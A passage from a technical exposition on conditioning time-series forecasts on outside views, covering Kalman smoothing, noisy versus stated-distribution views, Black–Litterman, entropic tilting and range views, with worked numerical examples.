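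3. At T+3 there is no view. The filter predicts 0.8 × 1.333 = 1.067, with variance 0.64 × 0.547 + 1 = 1.350.
4. The smoother leaves T+3 and T+2 alone, since no views come later.
5. At T+1 the smoother's coefficient J is 0.8 × 1/1.64 = 0.488. The later view raised the estimate for T+2 by 1.333, so the estimate for T+1 rises by 0.488 × 1.333 = 0.650.

The variances need a second smoothing equation:

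P(t|N) = P(t|t) + J [P(t+1|N) − P(t+1|t)] J'

At T+1 this gives 1 + 0.488² × (0.547 − 1.64) = 0.740. All six numbers match the table.

The agreement is exact for any linear Gaussian model whose view errors are independent across dates. Going forward, conditioning on one view after another gives the same result as conditioning on all of them together, because each step carries along the full mean and covariance of the state. Going backward, the smoother relies on the fact that later views affect x(t) only through x(t+1). Given everything known at date t,

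x(t) = x(t|t) + J [x(t+1) − x(t+1|t)] + a remainder

and the remainder is independent of all later states and views. Taking the mean and the variance of both sides, given all the views, produces the two smoothing equations. The covariance between neighbouring dates is J P(t+1|N), which is 0.267 for T+1 and T+2 here. A forecaster needs these covariances for the uncertainty of a sum, such as growth over a year.

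The bracket in the variance equation is never positive, because later views only add information. *Kalman Filtering and Smoothing for Improving Precision in Horvitz–Thompson Estimation* (2026) proves the corresponding inequality, that the smoothed variance is no larger than the filtered variance, for estimates of how common an infectious disease is.

Numerical analysts explain the agreement between the two methods differently. The new mean solves a system of linear equations whose matrix is Sigma⁻¹ + C' Omega⁻¹ C. When z contains the states and each view concerns a single date, this matrix has non-zero blocks only on the diagonal and immediately next to it. The natural way to solve such a system is to eliminate the unknowns in order from the first date to the last, then substitute back in reverse. *Kalman smoothing and block tridiagonal systems* (2013) shows that the Rauch–Tung–Striebel smoother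 does this. *Generalized Kalman Smoothing* (2016) extends this explanation to a second classical scheme, which solves the same equations in a different order.

In the example, the last diagonal entry after forward elimination is 0.741, so the filter's variance at T+3 is 1/0.741 = 1.350. Back substitution then gives 1.067, 1.333 and 0.650.

### What the filter misses

The filter alone, with the exact view, gives means of 0, 2 and 1.6. It is right about T+2 and T+3 but still forecasts 0 for T+1, because it never looks back. A more distant view makes this more obvious. Suppose that the view of 2 concerns the fifth step:

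| | T+1 | T+2 | T+3 | T+4 | T+5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Filter and smoother | 0.33 | 0.68 | 1.06 | 1.49 | 2 |

Both rows meet the view, but the first path is very unlikely under the model. It requires four quiet periods and then a disturbance of 2, which is two standard deviations.

Van Beek criticizes the scheme in van der Schans and Steehouwer's *Time-Dependent Black–Litterman* (2017) for lacking a backward pass. Abdelhakmi and Lim agree that it has none, but they interpret the investor's views as being about the current value of a hidden market state, and say filtering is the correct way to estimate that value. The scheme does need a backward pass if a view about period 5 is known today and the investor wants a forecast for period 4.

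The harm from this omission depends on how the forecast is used. Van der Schans and Steehouwer had in mind investors with views about the near future and a much longer horizon. The filter and the smoother give identical forecasts from the date of the last view onward, so the omission doesn't affect the forecasts for most of a long horizon. But a buy-and-hold investor also earns the returns of the early periods. If the states in the first example were returns, the filter's means would add up to 3.6 over three periods, and the smoother's to 4.58.

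### When the present is uncertain

The calculation so far assumes that x(T) is exactly zero. If x(T) instead has mean 0 and variance one third, as in the previous section, the backward pass needs one more step, from T+1 to T.

The variance of x(T+1) is now 0.64/3 + 1 = 1.213, and that of x(T+2) is 1.777. An exact view of 2 at T+2 raises the mean at T+1 to 1.093, compared with 0.976 when today's state was known exactly. The last smoothing coefficient is (0.8/3)/1.213 = 0.220, so the estimate of today's state rises from 0 to 0.220 × 1.093 = 0.240. Its variance falls from 0.333 to 0.308.

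The revision is small because two periods of new disturbances separate the view from the present. The noisy view, with Omega = 0.82, would raise the estimate by 0.164. At T+3 the forecast is 1.6 with variance 1 whether or not the present state is known exactly, because once an exact view fixes the whole state, nothing before it affects later forecasts.

### Exact views that repeat or contradict each other

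As Omega shrinks to zero, a noisy view smoothly becomes an exact one, provided that S has an inverse. Without an inverse, the formula cannot be used. The simplest example is entering the same exact view twice. C then has two identical rows and all four entries of S are 1.64, so S is singular.

The same problem arises when the filter processes the two views one at a time. After the first view, the variance of x(T+2) is zero, so the gain for the second is zero divided by zero. *Invariant Kalman Filtering with Noise-Free Pseudo-Measurements* (Goffin, Bonnabel and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem in tracking a crane's hook, where the cable's length gives an exact constraint on the hook's position and the filter applies that constraint repeatedly.

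Forecasters are more likely to include a redundant view by accident. Suppose someone fixes underlying growth at 1 in each of the next three periods and also fixes the three-period total at 3. The fourth view follows from the other three, so S is singular. If they fix the total at 4 instead, the views contradict one another, but S is the same singular matrix because it does not depend on the views' values.

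We can tell the two cases apart by finding a combination of views about which the model has no uncertainty, meaning a non-zero vector a with a' S a = 0. Here a is (1, 1, 1, −1), the sum of the three periods minus the total. Under the model, this combination always equals a' C m, which is zero. The views are redundant if a' v is also zero, and contradictory otherwise. With a total of 4, a' v is −1, so these views are contradictory.

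Many authors assume that the conditions neither conflict nor repeat one another. *Kalman Filtering in the Presence of State Space Equality Constraints* (2007) makes this assumption about exact constraints, which it enters as measurements with zero variance. Chan and colleagues require the matrix that selects the conditions to have full row rank, so that no condition is a combination of the others.

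The cleanest way to handle a redundant view is to delete it, which doesn't change the answer. A program that processes exact views one at a time can do this automatically. When the current variance of the viewed quantity is zero, the program should skip the view if the surprise is also zero, and otherwise stop and report a contradiction.

Another remedy is to replace the inverse with a pseudo-inverse. Goffin and colleagues factor the covariance matrix as Sigma = L L' and use the gain L (C L)⁺, where ⁺ marks the pseudo-inverse. They prove that, if the views have independent errors of equal variance, the ordinary gain converges to this one as that variance goes to zero. After the update, the variance in every viewed direction is zero, as it should be. For the view entered twice, each copy gets a gain of one half at T+2, and the forecast is 2.

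They also state the theorem for error matrices of any form, which is too general. Take two exact views about x(T+2), one of 2 and one of 3. If both errors have the same variance and it shrinks to zero, the forecast tends to 2.5. If the first variance is always a quarter of the second, the first view gets four times the weight and the forecast tends to 2.2. The limit is the same either way when views agree, but when they conflict, the pseudo-inverse gives one of many possible compromises, with a variance of zero, even though neither view supports it.

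The pseudo-inverse is also sensitive to rounding error. Calculating it requires inverting only the nonzero singular values of a matrix, which measure the matrix's size in different directions. Rounding turns zeros into tiny positive numbers, so the program treats any singular value below a threshold as zero. *Iterated Invariant Extended Kalman Filter (IterIEKF)* (2024) uses the limiting gain only for theoretical work, because a badly chosen threshold can make the program invert one of these tiny numbers and destabilise the filter.

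Many forecasters would add a little noise to the views. Abdelhakmi and Lim recommend this for an expert whose view is a combination of other views. With an error variance of 0.0001 on each of two identical views, the forecast for T+2 is 1.99994 instead of 2, and its variance is 0.00005. The noise has to be small enough to barely change the forecast but large enough for the computer to invert the matrix accurately. It also hides contradictions, since views of 2 and 3 would produce a forecast of almost exactly 2.5 without any warning, so it is safer to run the test above first.

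The smoother can fail even when the views are sensible, because J contains the inverse of P(t+1|t), the covariance matrix of the predicted state. If the state includes lagged values, as in a vector autoregression with two lags, the predicted state for T+1 contains the known values from period T. These have zero variance, so the matrix has no inverse. An exact view causes the same problem one period after its date, when the viewed value becomes a lag.

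Here the pseudo-inverse gives the correct J, because the directions with zero variance have zero covariance with everything else. Other versions of the backward pass avoid the difficulty by inverting only S + Omega for each date. One can sometimes remove the component that has no uncertainty, as *Kalman Filtering and Smoothing for Improving Precision in Horvitz–Thompson Estimation* does when the slope of its trend has zero variance.

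### Continuous time

Models of financial markets often let time run continuously, and there the effect of a view takes the form of a pull on the path. Abdelhakmi and Lim (2025), in *Dynamic Factor Models with Forward-Looking Views*, start from economic factors X(t), such as inflation or dividend yields, that return to a long-run mean μ:

dX(t) = Θ [μ − X(t)] dt + L dW(t)

Θ is the speed of return, and W is Brownian motion, the continuous-time version of a series of independent Gaussian disturbances. Today is time 0, and an expert gives a noisy view v about C X(H), a combination of the factors at a later time H. The conditioned factors follow an equation of the same form,

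dX(t) = Θ*(t) [μ*(t) − X(t)] dt + L dW*(t)

where W* is a Brownian motion under the conditioned probabilities. The factors still revert to a mean, but the speed and the mean now change over time, and the mean depends on the view. L stays the same, so the disturbances over a very short interval are as large as before.

Conditioning adds a term to the drift, the part of the equation that multiplies dt. This term is a matrix times v − C E[X(H) | X(t)], the difference between the view and the model's current forecast of the viewed quantity. The difference is the surprise again, recalculated at every moment as the factors move. The matrix contains the inverse of the view's variance given X(t), and this variance takes the place of S + Omega.

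With one factor, a long-run mean of zero and an exact view, the formulas are short. If θ is the original speed,

speed: θ coth(θ(H − t))

mean: v / cosh(θ(H − t))

where cosh and coth are the hyperbolic cosine and cotangent. The three-step example fits this if θ = −ln 0.8 ≈ 0.22 per period. With a view of 2 at the second step, the speed starts at 0.53, more than twice its original value. It reaches 1.02 with one period left and about 10 with a tenth of a period left, and it grows without limit as the date approaches. Meanwhile the mean to which the factor reverts rises from 1.82 through 1.95 to 2. After one period, the expected value is 0.976 and the variance 0.610, exactly as in discrete time.

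Up to the viewed date, a noisy view has the same effect on the factor as an exact view of a later date, with a value closer to the long-run mean. The noisy view in the example, 2 at the second step with Omega = 0.82, acts like an exact view of 1.76 at about step 2.58. More noise makes the equivalent date later and moves the value closer to zero. The same equivalence holds in the discrete model, where an exact view of 1.6 at T+3 has the same effect on T+1 and T+2 as a view of 2 at T+2 with an error variance of 1/0.64, or 1.56.

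With several factors, a noisy view may not be equivalent to an exact view at a later date. Abdelhakmi and Lim give an example with two factors that share the same disturbances but revert at different speeds. A noisy view about the second factor is equivalent to a later exact view for that factor, but no exact view, whatever its date and value, is equivalent for the first factor. The general equation for the conditioned factors still holds.

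A view about the factors can also change the equation for asset prices. If shocks to prices and factors are correlated, the coefficients that link expected returns to the factors are no longer constant but vary over time, and the view enters the equation as an additional variable. If the shocks are uncorrelated, the coefficients stay constant, and the view affects prices only through the path of the factors.

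## Is uncertainty about a view the same thing as measurement noise?

Suppose a forecaster using the three-step example states that underlying growth at T+2 has a mean of 2 and a variance of 0.82. With Omega = 0.82, the update in the previous section gives a mean of 1.333 and a variance of 0.547, neither of which matches the forecaster's view.

The update treats the 2 as a measurement, equal to the true future value plus an independent error, and averages it with the model's forecast of 0. But the forecaster may instead have meant that, after considering everything, including the model, they believe growth at T+2 is normally distributed with mean 2 and variance 0.82. This is a stated-distribution view, and it replaces the model's forecast of the viewed quantity. *Density-Conditional Forecasts in Dynamic Multivariate Models* (Andersson, Palmqvist and Waggoner, 2010) proposed conditions of this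 type, which give the full distribution of the restricted variables.

### The formula for a stated distribution

A stated distribution for T+2 does not determine the forecast for T+1 or T+3, since many joint distributions contain N(2, 0.82) at T+2. The usual choice keeps the model's account of how everything else depends on the viewed quantities. In a Gaussian model that account is

z = m + G (C z − C m) + a remainder, with G = Sigma C' S⁻¹

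The remainder is independent of C z and has covariance Sigma − G S G'. The view changes the distribution of C z from N(C m, S) to N(r, Omega), and G and the remainder stay as they were. Taking the mean and covariance of both sides gives

mean: m + Sigma C' S⁻¹ (r − C m)

covariance: Sigma − Sigma C' S⁻¹ (S − Omega) S⁻¹ C Sigma

Here r is the stated mean, and Omega is the covariance that the viewed quantities should have after conditioning, not the covariance of an error. Chan and colleagues get an equivalent result by working with the future shocks. They follow *Structural Scenario Analysis with Svars* (Antolin-Diaz, Petrella and Rubio-Ramírez, 2018) in choosing the shock distribution whose mean and covariance depart least from their unconditional values.

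The new mean is the same as for an exact view of r. Omega affects only the covariance, and we can see how by repeatedly drawing a value from N(2, 0.82) and conditioning on it as an exact view. Each exact view leaves a variance of 0.610 at T+1. The mean at T+1 also changes by 0.488 for each unit change in the drawn value, which adds 0.488² × 0.82 = 0.195 to the variance.

| | x(T+1) | x(T+2) | x(T+3) |
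|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy view of 2, Omega = 0.82: mean | 0.650 | 1.333 | 1.067 |
| Noisy view of 2, Omega = 0.82: variance | 0.740 | 0.547 | 1.350 |
| Stated distribution N(2, 0.82): mean | 0.976 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Stated distribution N(2, 0.82): variance | 0.805 | 0.820 | 1.525 |

The two kinds of view produce increasingly different forecasts as Omega grows. When Omega equals S, the stated-distribution formula returns the original Sigma, so the forecast shifts without narrowing. A noisy view with the same Omega moves the mean of the viewed quantity halfway to the stated value and halves the variance, from 1.64 to 0.82. When Omega is larger than S, a stated-distribution view widens the forecast, which a noisy view can never do.

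Forecasters who enter a survey's average as an exact view get the means of the stated distribution but too little spread. In the example, the exact view leaves a variance of 1 at T+3 instead of 1.525. Andersson and colleagues found the same problem in two empirical applications, where ignoring the uncertainty about the conditions made the distributions of the other variables too narrow.

### Which measurement would give the same answer?

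A program that accepts only noisy measurements can often still produce a stated distribution. It needs a measurement with a different value, v*, and a different error covariance, Omega*. Because the precisions of the forecast and the measurement add,

Omega* = (Omega⁻¹ − S⁻¹)⁻¹

v* = C m + S (S − Omega)⁻¹ (r − C m)

In the example, 1/0.82 − 1/1.64 is 1/1.64, so Omega* is 1.64, and v* is 1.64/0.82 × 2 = 4. To produce a mean of 2 and a variance of 0.82, the filter must be given a measurement of 4 with an error variance of 1.64.

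These numbers could come from an expert who starts from the model's forecast of 0 and then receives a private signal of 4.0 that is exactly as reliable as the forecast. The expert would average the two and report a mean of 2 with a variance of 0.82. Entering that report as a noisy measurement averages it with the model's forecast again. This counts the forecast twice and lowers the mean to 1.333. The conversion recovers the expert's private signal.

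The conversion works only when the stated variance is below the model's. With a stated variance of 2, above the model's 1.64, Omega* and v* both come out at −9.1. Putting these numbers into the update formula still gives the stated mean and variance, but an error cannot have a negative variance, and a measurement never makes a Gaussian forecast less certain. If the stated variance equals the model's, shifting the mean would take an infinitely large measurement with infinite noise.

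With several views, S − Omega has to be positive definite, so the stated variance must be below the model's for every linear combination of the viewed quantities. A forecaster can easily break this condition by accident. Suppose a forecaster in the example halves the model's variances at T+1 and T+2 and, having no opinion about the covariance, enters zero. The stated variance of the change in growth between the two periods is then 0.5 + 0.82 = 1.32, while the model's is 1 + 1.64 − 2 × 0.8 = 1.04. The forecaster meant to reduce the uncertainty but has stated a larger variance for the change than the model's. Anyone who uses a survey that reports the spread separately for each date could make this mistake.

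### News and noise

In *Incorporating External Information into DSGE Model Forecasts*, Del Negro and Schorfheide distinguish the same two cases for a nowcast, an outside estimate of the current quarter that the standard model forecast ignores. In their "noise" approach, the nowcast equals the truth plus an error, while in their "news" approach, the truth equals the nowcast plus an error. The choice arises whenever a modeller adds survey data, as in their *DSGE Model-Based Forecasting*, which adds nowcasts, interest rate forecasts and long-run expectations to the data of the Smets–Wouters model.

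The two equations differ in what the error is independent of. Under noise, the error is unrelated to the truth, as with a faulty instrument. Under news, the error is unrelated to the estimate, as when a forecaster has used all the available information and is surprised only by later events. If the error also has covariance Omega regardless of the model's data, then the truth given the estimate follows N(estimate, Omega), which is a stated-distribution view.

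The two assumptions imply different variances for the views around the model's forecast. With Omega = 0.82 in the example, the variance should be 1.64 + 0.82 = 2.46 if the view is noisy, but only 1.64 − 0.82 = 0.82 if it is news, because a good forecast varies less than the outcome.

Past data can therefore help to decide between noise and news. In a regression of outcomes on the model's forecasts and the outside forecasts, noise implies coefficients of one third and two thirds in the example. News implies 0 and 1, because the outside forecast already contains everything useful in the model's. Professional forecasters see the model's data and much more, so news seems the more natural starting assumption for them, though they may well fit neither. Noise suits a rough indicator that nobody has combined with other information.

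If the view is news, its stated variance Omega also cannot exceed the model's variance S. A forecaster who states a larger variance is not just adding information, and presumably thinks the model is overconfident.

### Jeffrey's rule and virtual evidence

Probability theory has the same distinction for events that either happen or don't. Under Richard Jeffrey's rule, a person states a new probability for an event and leaves all probabilities conditional on whether it happens unchanged. Judea Pearl's virtual evidence is an unreliable report, described by how much more likely the report is if the event happens than if it doesn't. Bayes' rule then determines the event's new probability.

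For example, suppose that in a model the probability of a recession is 20 percent, and the probability of an interest rate cut is 50 percent in a recession and 10 percent otherwise, or 18 percent overall. If someone states that the probability of a recession is 60 percent, Jeffrey's rule raises the probability of a cut to 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 10 = 34 percent. If instead a report arrives that is three times as likely before a recession as at other times, the odds of a recession rise from 1:4 to 3:4. The probability of a recession is then 43 percent and that of a cut 27 percent. The report would have to be six times as likely before a recession to raise the probability of a recession to 60 percent.

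A stated-distribution view is Jeffrey's rule for a continuous quantity, and a noisy view is virtual evidence. The difference matters most when there are several views. Suppose two experts both report a mean of 2 and a variance of 0.82 for growth at T+2:

- Treating the reports as two measurements with independent errors gives a mean of 1.6 and a variance of 0.328.
- Stating the same distribution twice changes nothing the second time, so the mean stays at 2 and the variance at 0.82.
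- If each expert combined the model's forecast with an independent private indication of 4.0, the right answer is a mean of 2.667 and a variance of 0.547.

The last mean is higher than either expert's because each saw only one of the two high indications. To combine such reports, a forecaster should first convert each one into its measurement.

The order of stated distributions also matters, unlike the order of noisy measurements, because a new one can undo an earlier one. If the forecaster first states N(2, 0.82) for T+2 and then N(0, 1) for T+3, the second statement lowers the mean at T+2 to 1.31. The forecaster has to impose them together for both to hold.

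### Investors' views in the Black–Litterman model

The best-known use of noisy views is the Black–Litterman model of asset returns, the single-period case of the framework of van Beek. The unknown quantity is μ, the vector of mean returns on all assets. Before any views,

μ ~ N(π, τV), with π = r_f + V w λ

where V is the covariance matrix of returns, w contains each asset's share of the total market, r_f is the risk-free interest rate, and λ is the extra return that investors require per unit of market variance. The small number τ determines how tightly the mean returns cluster around π. The investor's views are v = P μ + ξ, where ξ has covariance Omega. This is the view equation with P in place of C, so the update for noisy views applies, with π as the forecast's mean and τV as its covariance.

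Van Beek shows which state-space model produces the distribution N(π, τV). The model's only economic state is the price of risk, with mean λ and variance τ/σ², where σ² is the variance of the market's return. According to the capital asset pricing model, an asset's expected return above the risk-free rate is proportional to its covariance with the market. The vector of mean returns is therefore r_f, plus the price of risk times V w, plus asset-specific terms α. Van Beek gives α a covariance of τ times the part of V that is unrelated to the market. The uncertainty about the price of risk and about α then adds up to exactly τV. The model has only one period, so the filter updates once and the smoother has nothing to revise.

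A small example shows how the update uses the two parts. Two stocks have equal market shares, return variances of 0.04 and a covariance of 0.02. With a risk-free rate of 2 percent, λ = 2 and τ = 0.05, both have an expected return of 8 percent. An analyst forecasts 11 percent for the first stock, with an error variance of 0.002, which equals the model's variance for that stock's mean return. The update raises the first stock's expected return to 9.5 percent and the second's to 8.75 percent. The price of risk rises from 2 to 2.375, which adds 1.125 percentage points to each expected return. The first stock's α rises by 0.375 percentage points and the second's falls by the same amount.

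The model's practical appeal is that it spreads a view across assets. Van Beek explains that a portfolio optimiser given very different expected returns for two strongly correlated stocks will produce extreme opposing positions in them. Here the update shrinks the gap between the expected returns from 3 points to 0.75.

But the analyst's 11 percent has become 9.5, which is right only if the 11 percent is a noisy reading of the true mean return. If the analyst had already considered the market equilibrium in arriving at 11 percent, the stated-distribution formula applies, which leaves the first stock at 11 percent and raises the second to 9.5.

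### Entropic tilting

The stated-distribution formula assumes a Gaussian forecast, but many forecasts exist only as a large set of simulated outcomes. Entropic tilting can impose stated means, variances or probabilities on such a set. Robertson, Tallman and Whiteman (2002) adapted the method from asset pricing in *Forecasting Using Relative Entropy*.

They start with N simulated outcomes y_i, each with weight π_i = 1/N. The forecaster states the mean of one or more functions g(y). For example, stating the means of growth and of growth squared fixes the mean and variance of growth. Many sets of new weights π*_i would satisfy these requirements. The method picks the set that minimises the relative entropy

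K = Σ π*_i log(π*_i / π_i)

which is zero if the weights stay the same and grows as they move away from the original ones. The solution is

π*_i ∝ π_i exp(γ' g(y_i))

where the method chooses the vector γ to make the stated means hold. The simulated outcomes themselves do not change, only their weights.

Tallman and West (2022), in *On Entropic Tilting and Predictive Conditioning*, give a short proof that this tilted distribution is the closest to the model among those that meet the same requirements. The relative entropy of any other such distribution from the model equals the tilted distribution's relative entropy from the model plus the other distribution's relative entropy from the tilted distribution. The last term is never negative, so the other distribution cannot be closer to the model.

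In the Gaussian case, tilting gives the same answer as the stated-distribution formula. To impose a mean and a variance on x, growth at T+2, tilting multiplies the model's density by exp(γ₁ x + γ₂ x²). The result is still Gaussian, and because the factor involves only x, the distribution of growth at the other dates given x does not change. The formula rests on the same assumption. Robertson and colleagues work this out for two variables, and Chan and colleagues credit Antolin-Diaz and colleagues with a formal proof of the equivalence.

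In the example, the view N(2, 0.82) gives γ₁ = 2.44 and γ₂ = −0.305. A measurement of 4.0 with error variance 1.64 has a likelihood proportional to exp(2.44 x − 0.305 x²), so tilting multiplies the density by the same factor as the converted measurement. If the stated variance is 2, γ₂ is positive and the factor grows without limit in both tails, which no Gaussian measurement error can produce.

Tilting also lets the forecaster specify only part of a distribution. If they specify only a mean of 2 at T+2, γ₂ is zero. The means become 0.976, 2 and 1.6, and all variances and covariances stay the same. The forecaster who halved the variances at T+1 and T+2 doesn't have to specify a covariance either. Tilting on the two means and variances sets the covariance to 0.27, and the variance of the change in growth falls to 0.78, below the model's 1.04.

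The requirements can also come from financial markets or economic theory. Robertson and colleagues tilted the forecasts of a vector autoregression towards a path for the US federal funds rate taken from futures prices. In another application they imposed a Taylor rule, which links the central bank's interest rate to inflation and output. A forecaster can try many such restrictions without re-estimating the model.

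If the forecaster states a mean outside the range of the simulated outcomes, no set of weights can produce it. For distributions with very heavy tails, tilting towards a mean can fail even in theory. Tallman and West recommend stating quantiles in such cases. The solution then has a simple closed form given by Jeffrey's rule, which multiplies each simulated outcome's weight by the stated probability of its interval and divides by the model's probability of that interval.

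### Is a constraint data at all?

West (2024), in *Perspectives on Constrained Forecasting*, objects to treating imposed constraints as data. Ordinary conditioning assumes that someone observed a value drawn from the model's own distribution, but often nobody has observed anything. One of West's examples is a supermarket company that forecasts revenue for groups of stores and asks how the forecasts should change if total revenue hits some target. He argues that this is usually a decision problem and that conditioning is typically inappropriate.

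One of his alternatives keeps the original forecast distribution and chooses the point forecasts that minimize expected loss while adding up to the required total. With squared errors and equal weights, each forecast moves by the same amount. If underlying growth in the three-step example must total 3 over three periods, this rule gives 1, 1 and 1. Conditioning gives 0.72, 1.10 and 1.18, because growth at the later dates is more uncertain and has a higher covariance with the total.

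These answers suit different purposes. A company can use West's rule to choose which figures to publish if they have to add up and it still believes its original forecast. West emphasises that the correlations between series affect how large the losses might be, but they do not affect the chosen forecasts. A bank that wants to know how its loans would perform in a recession needs those correlations, so the rule would not help it much.

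West's other alternative is entropic tilting, with almost all the probability placed very close to the required total. He tried this on two correlated quantities with skewed distributions, requiring a 99.9 percent probability that their sum lies within half a percent of the target. The resulting medians matched, to two decimal places, those from a simulation of ordinary conditioning. So for a nearly exact constraint, his objection changes the justification for the forecast much more than the forecast itself. He calls the decision approach complementary to the traditional one.

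The objection can also be answered for hypothetical scenarios. "If growth turns out to be −2 percent, what will inflation probably be?" is a question about the model's joint distribution, and conditioning answers it even if nobody expects growth of −2 percent. The objection is stronger against adding noise to such a scenario, because a hypothetical value is not an estimate of anything and so has no error for Omega to describe. If a policymaker is going to bring the value about, the answer also depends on causal relationships, which are a separate problem.

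The objection is weakest when the view is someone's forecast. If a survey reports expected growth of 2 percent, that report is an observed event. A forecaster can use past surveys to estimate the joint distribution of the reported figure and actual growth, and the noise and news assumptions are two models of that distribution. Conditioning on the reported figure is then ordinary inference. West himself points to a Bayesian literature on correcting outside forecasts for bias and combining them.

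### Views given as ranges

Many people find it easier to give a range than a mean and a variance. Chan and colleagues argue that ranges suit forecasters who do not know a variable's exact future path, and that ranges are rarely used because of the computational burden. Their application mixes ranges and exact values for inflation, unemployment and the ten-year interest rate to imitate the Federal Reserve's 2020 stress test.

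A range view specifies only that the quantity will certainly lie between two limits. Conditioning on it cuts off the model's distribution outside the limits and rescales the rest. Suppose the view is that growth at T+2 will be between 1 and 3, which has a probability of 21 percent under the model. The result is a truncated normal distribution with mean 1.65 and variance 0.24. The mean is below the middle of the range because values near 1 are much more likely under the model than values near 3.

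The truncated distribution has sharp edges and is lopsided, so it is not Gaussian. The forecasts for T+1 and T+3 are not Gaussian either, because each is a multiple of growth at T+2 plus an independent Gaussian remainder. The Kalman filter keeps only a mean and a covariance, which no longer describe the whole distribution.

For a single range, the stated-distribution formula gives the correct means and variances at every date, but the wrong distributional shape, if the forecaster enters the truncated mean and variance, 1.65 and 0.24. At T+3, for example, the mean is 1.32 and the variance is 1.16. With ranges at several dates, the forecaster needs the means and covariances of a joint distribution truncated in several directions, which usually requires simulation.

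Maih uses truncated normals to represent anything from an exact view to no view. The view becomes exact as the truncation limits converge on a single value. If the untruncated distribution is the model's own, the forecast returns to the unconditional one as the limits move out to infinity. Between these extremes, tightening the limits gradually shifts and narrows the forecast for the other variables.

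Someone who says "growth will probably be between 1 and 3" might mean that the probability is 70 percent. Tilting then multiplies the model's density by 0.70/0.21, or about 3.4, inside the range and by 0.30/0.79, or about 0.38, outside it. The mean rises to only 1.03, and values outside the range remain possible.

A forecaster can instead put a limit on the mean. If the mean must be at least 2 at T+2, tilting sets it to exactly 2, since a higher mean would move the forecast further from the model. The forecast stays Gaussian, and growth itself can still fall below 2. With several such limits, the solution doesn't always meet each one exactly, although Tallman and West state that it does. Suppose the mean must be at least 2 at T+2 and at least 0.5 at T+3. A mean of 2 at T+2 already raises the mean at T+3 to 1.6, and lowering it to 0.5 would move the forecast further from the model.

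## How much noise should a view carry, and when does it conflict with the model?

The forecast can depend heavily on the value chosen for Omega, the variance of a noisy view's error. In the three-step example, the model's variance for growth at T+2 is S = 1.64, so an Omega of 0.82 gives the view two thirds of the weight. Halving Omega raises the weight to 80 percent, and doubling it lowers the weight to 50 percent. Maih lists several ways to choose this uncertainty and concludes that none is perfect.

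### Choosing Omega

If the view comes from a source with a track record, the obvious estimate of its noise variance, Omega, is the source's average squared error at the same horizon. This assumes the source will be about as accurate in future as in the past, and that its errors average zero. Suppose a source's mean squared error is 0.82, but it has overpredicted growth by 0.6 on average. Then 0.36 of the 0.82 comes from bias, which the forecaster can remove by lowering the view from 2 to 1.4 and setting Omega to 0.46. The forecast for T+2 becomes 1.09 instead of 1.33.

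Track records are often short. If 20 independent past errors give a variance estimate of 0.82, the 95 percent confidence interval for the variance runs from about 0.48 to 1.71, and the view's weight could be anywhere from 77 down to 49 percent. Forecasts several quarters ahead overlap, so their errors are correlated and the interval is wider. For a view on underlying growth, the forecaster also has to allow for measurement error in the published figures used to score the source.

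A survey also gives the spread of the respondents' forecasts, but this measures how much they disagree, which can be far smaller than their typical error. Suppose each respondent's error has variance 0.82 and any two errors have a correlation of 0.8, because all the respondents miss the same surprises. The expected variance across respondents is 0.2 × 0.82 = 0.164. The error variance of their average can't fall below 0.8 × 0.82 = 0.656, four times the variance across respondents, however many people answer. A forecaster who sets Omega to 0.164 gives the survey average a weight of 91 percent, when the weight should be at most 71 percent.

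Some surveys also ask respondents for probabilities. The variance of a respondent's stated distribution measures their perceived uncertainty, so using it as Omega assumes that they judge their own accuracy well. It also assumes that the distribution describes a measurement error and not, as in the previous section, a final opinion that should replace the model's forecast.

Investors who use the Black–Litterman model often have no track record for their views, and many set Omega in proportion to the model's own variance:

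Omega = k S

A single view then gets a weight of 1/(1 + k), whatever S is. The stock analyst in the previous section had k = 1, so the expected return moved halfway to the analyst's forecast. An investor can also choose the weight first and solve for k. A weight of two thirds requires k = 1/2, which makes Omega 0.82 in the three-step example.

This rule conveniently removes the effect of the Black–Litterman parameter τ on the revised means. Both S and Omega are proportional to τ, so it cancels out of the gain. But the rule assumes that the source is less accurate about the quantities for which the model's forecasts are more uncertain. If the model's variance is half what it should be, the rule will also set the source's error variance to half what it should be. The weight on the view stays the same, but the final variance is half what it should be.

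Finally, the analyst can state a level of confidence, as in van Beek's example of −2 percent growth, give or take a percentage point. Omega then depends on how sure the analyst is that growth will fall within that range. If the analyst is 68 percent sure, the standard deviation is about 1 and Omega is about 1, in squared percentage points. At 90 percent, the standard deviation is 0.61 and Omega is 0.37. People often state ranges that are too narrow, so a forecaster who has past ranges from the same person should check how often the outcome fell inside them.

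### Experts who know what the model knows

All these methods estimate the size of the view's error. The update also assumes that this error is independent of the model's error, an assumption that fails badly when an expert repeats the model's forecast and so adds no information. In the example, such an expert reports 0 for T+2. With Omega = 0.82, the update leaves the mean at 0 but cuts the variance from 1.64 to 0.547. It also narrows the forecasts for T+1 and T+3.

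A good track record for the expert does not solve the problem. The expert's past errors are the same as the model's, so their mean square is about 1.64, and an update with Omega = 1.64 still halves the variance.

To correct for this, let c be the covariance between the view's error ξ and the model's forecast deviation, which is the true value minus the model's forecast. For a single view,

covariance of the viewed quantity with the view: S + c

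variance of the view: S + Omega + 2c

The gain is the first divided by the second:

gain = (S + c) / (S + Omega + 2c)

remaining variance = (S Omega − c²) / (S + Omega + 2c)

When c is zero, these are the formulas for an independent error. Shared ignorance makes c negative. If neither the model nor the expert foresees a boom, growth exceeds the model's forecast, while the expert's error, the view minus the truth, is negative. With S = 1.64 and Omega = 0.82:

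| c | Gain | Remaining variance at T+2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.363 |
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.547 |
| −0.40 | 0.75 | 0.714 |
| −0.82 | 1.00 | 0.820 |
| −1.00 | 1.39 | 0.750 |

So a forecaster who ignores a moderately negative c moves the mean too little and reports a band that is too narrow. At c = −Omega the gain is 1, which is the "news" case of the previous section, where the expert has already used everything in the model's forecast. When c is below −Omega, the gain is above 1 and the forecast should move past the view. This happens when an expert has useful private information but stays too close to the model's forecast.

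For the expert who repeats the model's forecast, c is −S and Omega is S, so the numerator and denominator of the gain are both zero. If the expert adds a little random noise to the forecast, Omega is slightly larger than S, the gain is exactly zero, and the remaining variance is S, as it should be.

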